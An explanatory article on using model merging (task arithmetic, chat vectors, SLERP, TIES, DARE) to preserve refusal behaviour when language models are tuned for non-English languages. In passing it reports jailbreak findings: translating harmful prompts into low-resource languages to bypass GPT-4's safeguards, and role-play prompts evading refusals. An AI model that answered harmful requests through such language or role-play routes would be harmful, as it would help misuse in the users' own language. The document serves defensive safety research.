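# Merging models and swapping layers to keep safety in non-English languages

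## Why language-specialised models refuse less, and the idea of combining weights

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, without training further. One use is to keep language models safe in languages other than English. When a developer tunes a model to work better in Korean or Swahili, it often starts answering harmful requests it used to refuse. Safety training data are scarce in these languages but plentiful in English, so several research groups have trained a separate copy of the model to behave safely in English, then tried to transfer that behaviour to the Korean or Swahili copy by combining the two sets of weights.

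### Weights, layers and the stages of training

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, which are usually billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Two checkpoints of the same design have the same number of weights in the same places, so we can subtract one from the other.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which most of the weights sit in a stack of layers with the same layout. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that is often used in this literature, has 32 layers. Text enters the stack as lists of numbers, one for each word or word fragment. In each layer, an attention part mixes information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward part, also called the MLP, processes each position separately. Each of these parts is called a module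 and adds its output to its input.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word over a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this order. It also mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so a model can be useful without refusing anything.

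The most common form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. Refusal training uses either method with harmful prompts, for which the desired answer is a refusal or some other safe reply. To improve a model's Korean, developers can use SFT on Korean instructions or continue pretraining, the stage before post-training, by training the model to predict the next word in more plain Korean text.

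The base model is the checkpoint that all the models to be combined started from. It can be a raw pretrained model, but in much of this work it is a chat model that already refuses many harmful requests. A language expert is a copy of the base model trained further in one target language. A safety expert is a copy given further refusal training, usually in English.

### The gap between English and other languages

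English dominates the material for refusal training. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Swedish and French each had one single-language dataset. Most of the 144 are for testing, and only six consist of good example conversations written for training. The count stops in December 2024, but a later review of nearly 300 publications, cited in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), found that the language gap in safety research was still growing.

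Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, but unevenly. The problem became famous in 2023 with *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach. Translating harmful English prompts into four low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, counting a prompt as successful if it worked in any of the four. Zulu, the most effective, reached 53% on its own. Translation alone now mostly fails against commercial systems, and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that it no longer gets past the safeguards of the models tested.

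In widely spoken languages, the remaining gap can be small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts, scores answers from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Adding Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts to the English ones lowered the average score by only about 0.03 across twelve recent models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Two more models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in every language because a filter in front of the model blocked every prompt before the model could answer. Such a filter stays with the company that runs it, so a developer who downloads and tunes an open model has only the weights to rely on.

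Results are much worse for open models and rarer languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with more than 1% of the archive, but only 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%, such as Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B fell furthest, from 85.6% to 28.8%, while Gemma-2-9B still refused 70.3% in the low-resource group. The models also refused about 10% of harmless prompts in that group, so they had not simply lost the ability to refuse.

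*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an earlier result from Deng and colleagues, who found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when nobody was trying to trick the model.

Refusal is uneven across European languages too. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the harmful prompts in their test set in English, 2.3% in Polish and 34.6% in Latvian. They also took versions of Llama whose refusals had been removed and trained the refusals back in with DPO. They conclude that English examples alone are not enough, and their results for the model with 70 billion weights support this. After English-only training it still answered 19.8% of harmful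 Slovenian prompts, against 1.5% after training in twelve languages, though the twelve-language set was also twelve times as large. But for the model with 8 billion weights, English-only training did slightly better on average than twelve-language training. English refusal training can therefore transfer well to other languages, but how well seems to depend on the model and the language, partly because some languages share less of whatever English training changes.

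### What harmless tuning does to refusals

All of this concerns models as their makers released them. Tuning adds a second problem, even when the tuning data contain nothing harmful. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this across languages.

They generated 1,000 ordinary English prompts with answers, checked by hand that none touched on a safety topic, and had a language model translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They tuned six small chat models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on each of the nine versions. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. They then gave every model 440 harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark,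 in English and in the language it was tuned on. Native speakers corrected the translated prompts. They measured adversarial compliance, the share of these prompts that a model goes along with.

The largest rise they single out was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after one pass through the harmless Portuguese data. On English prompts, its compliance generally fell after tuning in other languages and barely changed after tuning in English. Anyone who tested it only in English would have concluded that it was as safe as before, or safer.

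For the smallest model of each family Hawkins and colleagues give exact figures in three languages:

| Model | Tuned in | Compliance on English prompts, before → after | Compliance on prompts in the tuning language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
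| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Tuning does not always raise compliance with harmful prompts. Qwen3-0.6B complied less after tuning, but it also became less likely to follow harmless instructions, which suggests general deterioration more than greater caution. Before tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of harmful prompts in English but only 17.7% in Portuguese, and Hawkins and colleagues allow that some of the later rise may come from better command of the language. A model that writes poor Hindi gives poor harmful answers in Hindi, so teaching it the language can also make it better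 at answering harmful requests. This explanation does not solve the developer's problem, because the tuning was meant to improve the model's command of the language.

The strength of the training also affects compliance. The results in the table came from fairly aggressive settings. A gentler run on Gemma-3-1B raised compliance on English prompts after English tuning to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% in the stronger run. But the gentler run still raised compliance on Portuguese prompts after Portuguese tuning from 17.7% to 42.5%.

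A developer could not tell from a model's general ability scores alone whether its compliance had risen or fallen. On a short version of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, Gemma-3-1B's scores tended to rise along with its compliance, while Llama-3.2-1B's scores fell as its compliance rose. In most of the other models, compliance fell while scores held steady or improved.

The result is less certain for bigger models. Hawkins and colleagues briefly tested three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, in English and Hindi only. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied more on English prompts and the two Qwen models complied less, the same split as among the small models. The Irish results are the weakest part of the study, because native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate.

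A model tuned for one language can improve on a general exam and still refuse harmful requests in English, yet answer them in the language its users speak. Someone who runs only the first two checks would miss this. Hawkins and colleagues advise testing in several languages and taking particular care with small models. Their tuning sets were much smaller than those for a serious language expert, which may use tens of thousands of examples. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) trained experts on that scale, and the unsafe rate of their Korean expert rose steeply.

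### Safety and language ability as two changes to one base

An obvious repair is more refusal training, in the target language, alongside the language data. It needs safety examples that mostly do not exist in that language, and it needs another training run. The alternative starts from an idea that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They took a model before and after fine-tuning on some task and subtracted the first set of weights from the second, number by number. They named the result a task vector:

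τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights. One can add τ to any model of the same design, scaled by a factor λ that sets how strongly it acts:

θ_new = θ + λτ

With λ = 1, adding τ to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model. Ilharco and colleagues also tried subtracting a vector and adding several at once. When they trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with hardly any loss in ordinary text prediction. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. In image classifiers, a model with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists, and one with eight added kept 91.2%.

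Researchers hope to combine language ability with safety by training two copies of one base model, one on Korean and one on English refusals, and taking a task vector from each. If the Korean vector holds the language ability and the English one holds the refusals, adding both to the base might give a model that writes good Korean and refuses harmful requests in it, without training on any Korean safety examples.

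How well this works depends on how much the two sets of changes conflict. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the language expert and 0.48 in the safety expert. The changes are +0.03 and −0.02, which add up to +0.01, so the combined model has 0.51, a value that matches neither expert. A few such weights do no harm, but if the two vectors conflict in the weights that matter most, the combined model may be bad at both jobs. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different image tasks were mostly close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this near-independence as the assumption behind addition. It also warns that a network's response to its weights is far from linear, so adding two sets of changes can produce behaviour that neither would suggest.

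*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives some theoretical support for merging. It proves that adding task vectors lets a transformer learn several tasks at once when the tasks are unrelated or aligned. But the tasks in the proof are yes-or-no classifications that depend on a single pattern, which is very different from declining a request in Swahili. It is also doubtful that safety and language are unrelated in the sense the proof requires. If 1,000 harmless Portuguese examples can change how often a model refuses, then the Portuguese vector already contains a change in safety behaviour, even if nobody intended it. The safety vector has to outweigh that change as well as add refusals.

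Researchers have tried three ways of combining the changes. The first adds a weight difference that encodes safe behaviour to an already trained language expert. The second merges whole models, computing each weight of a new model from the matching weights of the language expert and the safety expert, for instance by averaging them. The third, layer swapping, takes some layers intact from the safety expert and the rest from the language expert, so no layer has to hold both changes.

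## Preparing the models and the formulas for combining them

Combining two models makes sense only if each weight has the same function in both. The models therefore need the same architecture. They also have to come from the same base model, because averaging two models of identical design from different companies would still produce nonsense. Further training must not have moved either model's weights too far from that base.

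### Why the models need a common starting point

The units inside a layer have no natural order. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to questions in position 1 and one that responds to names in position 2, and a second network has the same units in swapped positions. Both networks work equally well because the next layer in each has learned which position carries which signal. But averaging their weights produces two identical units that respond equally to questions and names, so the next layer can no longer distinguish between them.

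The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* explains that a layer's n units can be arranged in n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1) without changing what the network computes. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a real layer has thousands of units. Transformers allow other such changes, such as reordering the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Two models that start from the same trained checkpoint avoid the problem of mismatched units, because fine-tuning mostly leaves each unit's role in the base model unchanged.

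Researchers test whether two models fit together by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

Researchers raise α from 0 to 1 in small steps, moving from one model's weights to the other's, and measure the loss (the error in the model's predictions) at each step. If the loss stays about as low along the way as at the two ends, the models have linear mode connectivity. A rise in loss between the ends is called a barrier. The plain average of the two models is the midpoint, α = 0.5, so a high barrier there means that the averaged model predicts poorly.

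In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of each of several randomly initialized image classifiers and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, error at weights between those of the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. When the copies shared the first part of training, this rise in error disappeared once the shared part reached 3% of training for a small network and 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one. It made no difference whether the copies then trained for the remaining steps or for the full length again. A partly trained checkpoint is therefore a better starting point for merging than identical random weights.

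Language models fine-tuned from the same base share far more than 20% of their training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested this kind of case, again with image models, and found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between two copies trained from random weights. The fine-tuned copies' weights also ended up much closer together. On a set of clip-art images, the distance between them was 178, compared with 822 for the copies trained from random weights.

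In both studies the two copies learned the same task, whereas a language expert and a safety expert learn different things, so these results support merging them only indirectly. Merging may also be less reliable for language tasks than for image tasks. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a few separate low-loss regions. A shared base model therefore makes a successful merge likely but does not guarantee it.

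*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reports some recent progress on merging models without a shared base. Li and Shen interpolated between independently trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. For the version with 1 billion weights, the barrier was 4.60. On the usual natural-log scale, the worst model on the line gave the correct next word about a hundredth of the probability that the originals gave it. Reordering and rotating one model's weights to resemble the other's did not lower the barrier, which was then 4.75. Training such transformations on text, for both models at once, lowered it to 0.23. The barrier stayed much higher for a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion weights. The method also needs matching architectures and vocabularies, and it requires training, when the main attraction of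 merging is that it needs none. Li and Shen measured only how well the models predict text, so nobody knows whether refusals would survive the procedure.

### How far the weights can drift

Even with a common base, distance matters. The survey gives a standard bound for the average of two trained models:

loss(average) − mean loss of the two models ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K measures how sharply the loss curves, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound on the damage. The bound is only a maximum, so a distant pair may still merge well, but it explains why researchers prefer experts whose weights have moved little.

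How far a language expert's weights have moved from the base model depends mostly on how its developers trained it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that SFT usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, while long continued pretraining can change it by around 0.03. An expert tuned on tens of thousands of Korean instructions is therefore much easier to merge than one trained on billions of words of Korean text. The second kind is often better at Korean, so developers have to trade Korean ability against ease of merging.

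Merging models during language training can reduce forgetting. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) split their training data into slices, trained two copies of the model on one slice each, merged the copies, and started the next two slices from the result. They assume that each copy's changes consist of a useful part plus random error, so averaging K copies shrinks the error by a factor of √K. The model's weights also change less in total than if it had trained on the slices one after another. They turned Llama-3-8B into a Bulgarian assistant this way, and it beat Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 10.9% on Bulgarian tests and 1.3% on English ones. They measured forgetting as lost knowledge and skill. Refusals may behave the same way, but the paper did not test that.

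Computing a task vector also requires subtracting the right base model. WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model, was built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens (words or word fragments), mostly code. Yu and colleagues found that WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Subtracting Llama 2 therefore gives a vector that consists almost entirely of changes from Code Llama's pretraining. Similarly, a safety vector computed against the wrong checkpoint would include the effects of any other training between that checkpoint and the safety-tuned model.

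### When the vocabularies differ

Language experts often break the rule about matching architectures because their vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a model reads and writes, is larger than the base model's. A vocabulary built mainly for English splits Korean or Chinese words into many small pieces, so developers often add tokens for the new language before they continue pretraining. The embedding layer at the bottom of the network has one row of weights for each token, and so does the output layer at the top, which uses each row to score that token as the next one. If the base model has 32,000 tokens and the expert has 60,000, these layers have different numbers of rows and we cannot subtract one model's weights from the other's there, though the layers in between still match.

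The simplest solution is to keep the language expert's own versions of those two layers and apply the arithmetic only to the others. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with continued pretraining in Traditional Chinese and a different vocabulary size. It added the weight difference between Mistral's chat and base models to all the other layers, at half strength. GPT-4 gave the result 7.77 out of 10 on a set of chat questions, against 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version, so the model could learn to chat without any change to the two outer layers. The test did not cover refusals.

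The other solution is to make the layers match first. Arcee's open-source library *mergekit*, the usual tool for merging, can build a joint vocabulary from all the models and fill in the missing rows. If a model lacks a token, it gets the base model's row for that token. If the base model lacks it too and only one model has it, the others get that model's row. Otherwise they get an average of the available rows. A Korean token that exists only in the language expert thus has the same row in every model before the merge, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The user can also keep only one model's vocabulary, or use a companion tool to move one model's vocabulary into another beforehand. An older default in *mergekit* cut both layers down to the smallest size among the models, which would usually discard the tokens that the developers had added for the new language.

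Two vocabularies can also have the same size but different contents. Merging the models then raises no error but mixes the rows of unrelated tokens, so it is worth comparing the vocabularies token by token. The special tokens that mark where a user's turn begins and ends need the same check, because chat models from different makers use different ones. *mergekit* lets the user choose which model each special token comes from, but it is simpler to train both experts with the same chat format.

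### Weighted averaging and task arithmetic

Once the models match, the merge itself is short. Let τ_L be the language expert's task vector, or language vector for short, and τ_S the safety expert's, the safety vector. A weighted average of the two experts is

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_L + αθ_S

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the safety expert. Each expert is the base plus its own vector, so the same formula can be written as

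θ_new = θ_base + (1 − α)τ_L + ατ_S

In averaging, the two shares add up to 1, so adding more of the safety vector means adding less of the language vector, and one can be added in full only if the other is left out. However, averaging does not require the base model's weights, as long as both experts came from that model.

Task arithmetic removes this restriction. Instead of the single factor λ that Ilharco and colleagues use, a more flexible form in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) gives every vector its own:

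θ_new = θ_base + λ_L τ_L + λ_S τ_S

Setting both factors to 0.5 gives the equal average again. Setting λ_L = 1 adds a scaled safety vector to the unchanged language expert. Developers usually find good values by trying several and testing each merged model. For a safety merge, they need one test of language ability and another with harmful prompts in the target language, because the factor that gives the best result on one test may give a bad result on the other.

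As an example, take four weights, with the changes

τ_L = (0.4, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1)
τ_S = (−0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.0)

The equal average adds half of each vector to the base, for a total change of (0.15, −0.25, 0.25, 0.05). Task arithmetic with both factors at 1 adds (0.3, −0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

### SLERP

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. In the example, the language vector has a length of 0.46 and the safety vector 0.59, but their average has a length of only 0.39, less than either. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) avoids this by moving from one vector to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. With Ω as the angle between the vectors and t as the share of the second one, the formula is

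τ_new = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · τ_L + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · τ_S

The angle in the example is about 86 degrees. Halfway along the arc, at t = 0.5, both fractions are 0.68, whereas averaging would use 0.5 for each. The result is (0.20, −0.34, 0.34, 0.07), with a length of 0.53.

Alexandrov and colleagues give this version of SLERP, which works on task vectors. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for the models' full weights, where the result is nearly the same as ordinary averaging. Two experts from one base model have almost the same weights, so the angle between them is close to zero and the fractions are very close to 1 − t and t. Results reported for SLERP may therefore come from either of two quite different merges. SLERP also combines only two models at a time, which is enough for one language expert and one safety expert.

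### TIES

Averaging and task arithmetic treat every change alike, including tiny ones that have no effect and pairs that cancel each other out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method that deals with both. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge":

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest k% of changes, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
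2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed changes from all the models. The sign of the sum becomes the sign for that weight, so the direction with the greater total size wins.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign. Zeros do not count towards the average.

The merged vector is then multiplied by a factor λ and added to the base model. Yadav and colleagues suggest k = 20 and λ = 1 when there is no data for choosing better values.

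In an example with four weights and k = 50, trimming reduces the language vector to (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0) and the safety vector to (0, −0.3, 0.5, 0). The sums are 0.4, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the elected signs are plus, minus and plus, and the fourth weight does not change. Only the second weight has two nonzero changes to average, −0.2 and −0.3. The merged vector is (0.4, −0.25, 0.5, 0).

| Method | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
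|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language vector | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Safety vector | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Equal averaging | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Task arithmetic, both factors 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SLERP on task vectors, t = 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| TIES, top half, λ = 1 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third weight matters most for safety here, since the safety expert changed it more than any other weight. Averaging halves that change, from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the language expert left the weight alone. SLERP keeps about two thirds of the change. Task arithmetic and TIES both keep all of it, but at the second weight task arithmetic adds the two experts' changes together and reaches −0.5, a larger change than either expert made. TIES stays at −0.25 there.

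The first weight shows a drawback of TIES, which discards the safety expert's reduction of 0.1 completely and applies the language expert's 0.4 in full. This would happen even without the trimming step, because 0.4 outweighs 0.1 in the election. With only two models, the larger change always decides the election. If continued pretraining has moved the language expert's weights ten times as far as refusal training moved the safety expert's, TIES will keep the language expert's change in nearly every conflict.

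Trimming also risks weakening refusals. Yadav and colleagues found that models for eleven tasks performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them, but refusing harmful requests was not one of the tasks. If refusal training works through many small changes, trimming could remove a good part of them.

In their own comparison, Yadav and colleagues merged several specialist models into one and measured its average performance across the tasks. With T5-Large, an older language model, TIES scored 76.9, task arithmetic 73.3 and plain averaging 59.6, while the separate specialists averaged 88.8. With fixed settings on the smaller T5-Base, task arithmetic scored 73.2 and TIES 69.7. The advantage of TIES over task arithmetic grew with the number of models, so TIES offers less benefit when merging only two.

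Aakanksha and colleagues, who found that SLERP best balanced safety and general ability, print a simplified TIES formula that behaves differently from the original. It chooses each weight's sign by counting models instead of adding up the sizes of their changes, so when two models disagree, they tie and the change disappears. It also divides by the total number of models, including those that left the weight unchanged. In the example, this would shrink the safety change in the third weight to 0.25, the same as plain averaging. The team ran their merges with *mergekit*, so the printed formula may only loosely describe what the software did.

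### DARE

Yu and colleagues' method, DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), thins out a task vector by setting a random share p of its changes to zero and dividing the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, nine changes in ten are set to zero and the rest become ten times as large.

The rescaling keeps each change the same on average. A change δ has a chance p of becoming 0 and a chance 1 − p of becoming δ/(1 − p), so its expected value is

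p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

A single weight can still end up far off. With p = 0.5, the safety change in the third weight of the example becomes either 0 or 1.0. But each unit in a large model adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so most of these errors cancel out. Yu and colleagues measured this on WizardMath-7B, a model tuned for mathematics. After they dropped 90% of its changes and rescaled the rest, the numbers passing through each layer had a similarity to the originals above 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. Larger models can lose even more of their changes. The version with 70 billion weights still worked well after losing 99%, while those with 7 and 13 billion did not.

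The rescaling works only when changes are dropped at random. When Yu and colleagues instead removed the smallest 70% of changes, as in TIES trimming, and scaled up the rest, a 7-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 46.7 to 0.4. The remaining changes are already the largest, so scaling them up changes the model too much.

DARE fails when the changes are large. For WizardCoder, Yu and colleagues computed the task vector from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama and dropped 10% of it. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 63.4 to 0. The random error that DARE adds to each weight may explain this. Its typical size is |δ| · √(p/(1 − p)). For a change of 0.01 and p = 0.1, that is about 0.0033, already larger than most changes that SFT makes. For a change of 0.0002, the usual limit when the vector is computed from Code Llama, even p = 0.9 adds only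 0.0006. A language expert with long continued pretraining may have changes as large as WizardCoder's from Llama 2, so DARE is a risky choice for it.

DARE only prepares the task vectors, so another method has to merge them. DARE-TIES, for example, applies DARE and then merges with TIES. The gains from DARE vary. When Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, the model merged with TIES alone solved 15.8% of the school mathematics problems, and the one merged with DARE-TIES solved 36.2%. The model merged with plain task arithmetic solved 66.3%, slightly more than the mathematics model on its own.

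### Choosing a method when the expert has drifted

The closest published parallel to merging a heavily trained language expert comes from medicine. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged the chat version of Llama 2 7B with Meditron-7B, a Llama 2 model with extensive further pretraining on medical text. They tried four methods and tested the results on medical and general exams:

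| Model | MedMCQA (medical exam) | MMLU (general exam) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Meditron | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Averaging | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| SLERP | 36.9 | 48.0 |
| TIES | 32.3 | 45.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 27.6 | 41.2 |

The two simplest methods beat both original models, and DARE-TIES did worst of the four, which is expected if Meditron's pretraining changed the weights too much for random dropping. Averaging and SLERP scored almost the same, consistent with SLERP on full weights being close to an average. This comparison covers only one pair of models and has no safety test, so it doesn't show which method is best for refusals. But it is a good reason to include plain averaging in any comparison, especially since trying another method takes little work. *mergekit* loads only the weights required at each step, so it can merge large models on an ordinary laptop, and changing the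 method takes a few lines in a settings file. The same file can set a different mix of the two models for each layer, or for the attention and feed-forward parts. It can also take whole layers from one model, as layer swapping does.

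## Adding a chat model's weight difference to a language expert

A developer who wants to make a language expert safer does not always have to train a safety expert first. Companies that publish open models often release both a raw pretrained model and the chat model they made from it. Subtracting the first from the second gives a task vector known as the chat vector, which holds everything that post-training changed, including the refusals. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the name, added this vector to models with continued pretraining in Chinese or Korean:

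θ_new = θ_CP + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Here θ_CP is the base model after continued pretraining in the target language.

Huang and colleagues took their main chat vector from Llama 2. Meta had trained the chat version with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Repeating this in Chinese would take Chinese-speaking raters and a lot of computing, and Huang and colleagues could not get the data Meta had used. The subtraction needs only the weights of the base and chat models, which anyone can download.

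### The Chinese safety tests

Huang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, from sources such as news, Wikipedia and government reports. They then fine-tuned some versions on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers by GPT-4. They also put Meta's chat model through the same two stages, to see whether it would still refuse harmful requests.

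For the main test they drew 200 prompts from each of seven categories in a Chinese safety benchmark by Sun and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was safe. The table gives the unsafe rates for the four categories that differed most, and the average over all seven:

| Model | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Privacy | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese pretraining, SFT | 66.0% | 24.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
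| Chat model, Chinese pretraining, SFT | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Base model, Chinese pretraining, plus chat vector | 13.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Base model, Chinese pretraining, SFT, plus chat vector | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

A model trained the ordinary way, with pretraining and then SFT, gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of insult prompts. Adding the chat vector to that model reduced the rate to 7.5%. In the other three categories (physical harm, mental health and ethics), the model gave unsafe answers to at most 4% of prompts even without the vector, so there was little room for improvement. The rate for physical harm rose slightly with the vector, from 1.5% to 2.0%.

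The comparison with the retrained chat model is more informative, because both models include Meta's post-training and training on the same Chinese data. For insults, the gap between 7.5% and 13.0% is only 11 prompts out of 200 and could partly be luck. But over all seven categories, the model with the added vector gave 47 unsafe answers out of 1,400, and the retrained chat model gave 110. The likely reason is that Chinese training changed some of the weights that the retrained model's refusals depended on, much as harmless tuning did in the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues. The vector was added after the Chinese training, so that training could not damage it.

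One prompt asked how to get each new password from a bank system that keeps changing them. The model with ordinary SFT suggested brute-force attacks, and the retrained chat model suggested monitoring the bank's network traffic. Both models with the chat vector declined and referred the user to the bank.

The vector helped less against prompts designed to get around refusals. On 1,000 prompts that used role play, the model with SFT alone was unsafe 46.6% of the time. Adding the vector lowered this to 32.1%, about the same as the retrained chat model's 31.3%. The model with the vector but no SFT did best, at 23.0%, but it also failed to reply in Chinese most often.

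### Answers in the wrong language

When Huang and colleagues checked which language the answers were in, they found that this last model had answered only 62.6% of the main safety prompts in Chinese. Most of the other answers were presumably in English, the problem the paper describes. The effect was much stronger in Chinese-LLaMA, a 13-billion-weight model to which another team had given continued pretraining in Chinese. That team had also released a version with SFT, so Huang and colleagues could try the vector on both, at full and at half strength:

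| Chinese-LLaMA version | Unsafe rate on insult prompts | Safety prompts answered in Chinese | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT, full vector | 2.5% | 20.9% | 7.07 |
| No SFT, half vector | 47.5% | 99.9% | 4.61 |
| SFT, no vector | 5.0% | 100% | 7.58 |
| SFT, full vector | 2.0% | 48.1% | 7.86 |
| SFT, half vector | 1.5% | 100% | 7.89 |

The helpfulness scores are GPT-4's ratings of the answers to 80 ordinary questions in Chinese.

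The first version did well on the unsafe rate, but it answered nearly four in five safety prompts in the wrong language. The unsafe rate does not reflect this because GPT-3.5 was told to judge only whether an answer was safe and appropriate. A refusal in English still protects against misuse, but it is much less useful to someone who asks in Chinese about their mental health, one of the seven categories, and cannot read the reply.

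The same version gave Chinese answers to 65.0% of the ordinary questions, about three times its share on safety prompts. This suggests that the vector carried over refusals as the English sentences Llama 2 had learned. In one published example consistent with this, the Traditional Chinese model with the vector and no SFT was asked in Chinese how to obtain drugs and declined in English. Checking the language of answers only on everyday questions would therefore underestimate the problem, so safety tests should include that check too.

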